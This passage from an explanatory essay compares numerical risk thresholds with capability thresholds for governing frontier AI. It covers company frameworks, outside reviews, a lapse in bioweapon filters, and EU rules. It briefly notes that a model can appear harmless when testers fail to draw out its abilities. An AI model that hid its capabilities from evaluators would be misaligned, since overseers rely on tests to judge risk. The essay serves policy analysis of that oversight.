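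The experts' figure is about four times the unacceptable level under the UK's nuclear limits. The superforecasters' figure is half the unacceptable level, but still about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. Although the two groups disagree by a factor of eight, the limits would require efforts to reduce the risk in either case. The comparison isn't exact, because the British limits apply to a single plant and the forecasts cover all AI. Someone who expects AI to prevent many deaths from disease might also accept more risk from AI than from a power plant.

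### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they deal directly with harm to the public. A company profits from a release, but other people bear much of the danger, so the company may accept more risk than society would. A capability threshold addresses this only if the capability it limits is the one that causes the harm.

Risk thresholds also make it easier to treat different dangers consistently. Suppose one company's capability thresholds leave a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths from a biological attack and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of the same number from a cyberattack. The company could probably save more lives by moving some of its safety budget from cyberattacks to biological attacks, but the capability thresholds don't reveal this. Koessler and her co-authors concede that risk estimates would reveal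 it even without a limit.

Setting a limit in advance also prevents a company from waiting for the estimate and then declaring the risk acceptable. It ties the estimate to a decision, so staff can't just file it away. A regulator that limits risk doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could be obsolete in a year, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones. But the regulator needs more expertise, because checking a risk estimate is harder than checking whether a company has installed a filter.

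The strongest objection to setting limits this way is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.0% with AI help, but his 90% range ran from 0.15% to 13%. A limit of 2% would allow the release if the rule used his central estimate, but not if it used the upper end of his range. A workable rule therefore has to specify which figure to use. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are severe and irreversible, which would favour a figure near the upper end, though the rule would then block more safe releases.

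Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that nobody can foresee them all or hold the developer responsible for every one. Koessler and her co-authors reply that the limit can be restricted to some effects. They think it is easiest to justify for single events that cause great harm and for which no other company that built a product on the model could be held accountable.

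People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, partly because they disagree about the value of a life, future generations and how cautious to be. But an AI company already makes these choices whenever it releases a model. Participants at the 2025 meeting warned that a precise probability can hide value judgements, so a regulator that publishes a limit should also publish its reasons.

Koessler and her co-authors conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely primarily on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds more weight if risk estimates became more reliable, and would prefer regulators to set them, since companies don't bear all the harm.

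Under this proposal, a company could find that its capability threshold permits more risk than its risk threshold, and keep the capability threshold anyway because the model is very useful or the estimate looks doubtful. That is reasonable if the estimate is poor, but it also renews the temptation to explain away unwelcome results, which the limit was partly meant to remove. Requiring the company to give a regulator its reasons before going ahead would reduce that temptation without making a weak estimate decisive.

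### The incentive to produce low estimates

A fixed limit stops a company from changing what it considers acceptable, but gives it a reason to lower its risk estimate instead. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, for example, lowering the probability of each of the nine uncertain steps by only five percentage points would cut an attempt's chance of success from 6.4% to 3.3%. An outsider would find it hard to prove that any one of those changes was dishonest.

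Koessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. Regulators could check companies' estimates or make their own. Companies could be required to include more outside assessors with different backgrounds. They could also have a different assessor estimate the risk at each stage of a disaster. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance that AI helps someone plan a weapon, and other groups the chances that AI helps them acquire, produce and release it. No group would estimate the total risk, so it would be harder to aim for a convenient answer.

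The company could still influence the result by choosing the stages. If it added an unnecessary stage with a 50% chance of success, it would halve the estimated risk. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the stages in advance. Regulators and companies also need each other's information, because governments know more about terrorists and companies know more about their models.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, independently reviewed this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR didn't have to show that the risk was high to reach that conclusion. It had seen some non-public material, and when it published an updated review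 in May (METR, 2026), it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review when a risk report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree and omits information an outside expert would need. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also ask for one. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

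A company can also underestimate a risk by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on those chats for about 11 months, a failure Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anyone who estimated the risk during that time assuming the filters were always on would have used a wrong input, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not have noticed.

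Capability thresholds can be manipulated too, because a model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. OpenAI says it treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

### Ten developers under one limit

A limit for each company doesn't limit the total. Suppose ten developers each stay just below a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

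1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 100,000

If the limit applied to each model instead, and every developer released five models a year, the total could reach 1 in 20,000.

Combined risk is less of a problem for nuclear plants, because few people live close to more than one or two, but AI models can affect people anywhere. If each of ten developers exposed everyone on Earth to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the expected deaths could total 80,000 a year, compared with 8,000 for a single developer.

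The figure of 1 in 100,000 is close to the maximum, and the total would be lower if the risks overlap. If the same terrorists could use any one of the ten models, the other nine may add very little risk. But each company could then argue that its own release makes no difference, as in the earlier example of two companies with similar models.

A regulator could limit the total risk from all developers and divide that limit among them. If the total were one in a million, each of ten developers would get a limit of 1 in 10 million. To make room for an eleventh, the regulator would have to hold some of the allowance in reserve or reduce the others' shares. It could also let companies trade their shares. If one company can remove a given amount of risk for $1 million and another would have to spend $10 million, the second could pay the first to do more, which would achieve the same total at lower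 cost. Trading only works if the companies' risk estimates are good enough to compare. A national regulator also has no power over developers abroad who ignore the limit.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In its current policy, effective from July 8, it argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. The companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

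The arithmetic partly supports a developer's argument that stopping alone would barely reduce the total risk. If ten developers each impose a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people, the total is about 1%. If one of them stops, the total falls only to about 0.9%. But that still prevents an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and if all ten developers used the same argument to continue, the total would stay at about 1%.

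Anthropic's policy includes some protection against misuse of the argument. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about these constraints is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

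OpenAI's limits can also depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" under its April 2025 framework if a rival had already released a similar one.

### Rules and practice in late 2026

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and proceed only if it is. Otherwise they must add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess the risk again. Developers would follow the same steps under a risk threshold, but the code doesn't set a maximum probability.

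The code doesn't require companies to estimate risk in numbers. They can use percentages and euros, but they can also describe a risk as "moderate", or combine "unlikely" with "high" impact. For the main risks, companies must define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They may add risk estimates to those tiers. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and people getting around safeguards.

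CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define it before they assess a model, so they can't quietly relax it just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks between assessments, but the code requires them to explain any change and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so officials would at least know that a limit had changed.

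OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, partly to meet the code's requirements. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes tiers of model ability for each of these risks, but none for harmful manipulation, for which it is still developing a method. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", but its rules for that decision don't define those levels numerically.

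Anthropic's policy also uses capability thresholds, including the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It requires the company to publish risk reports every three to six months and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. When it introduced the reports, Anthropic (2026) said they would "quantify risk". But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August edition stated the overall misalignment risk in words, raising the estimate to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise set limits on capabilities when the company introduced it in 2024.

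The thresholds for acceptable risk in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't include a maximum probability of a stated harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's earlier framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still most commonly use capability thresholds to decide what risk is acceptable, and that they measure added risk against different baselines.

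OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in 2026 shows a capability threshold in use. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to stronger safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI's rules allow such a release once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, but do not specify how large that risk may be.
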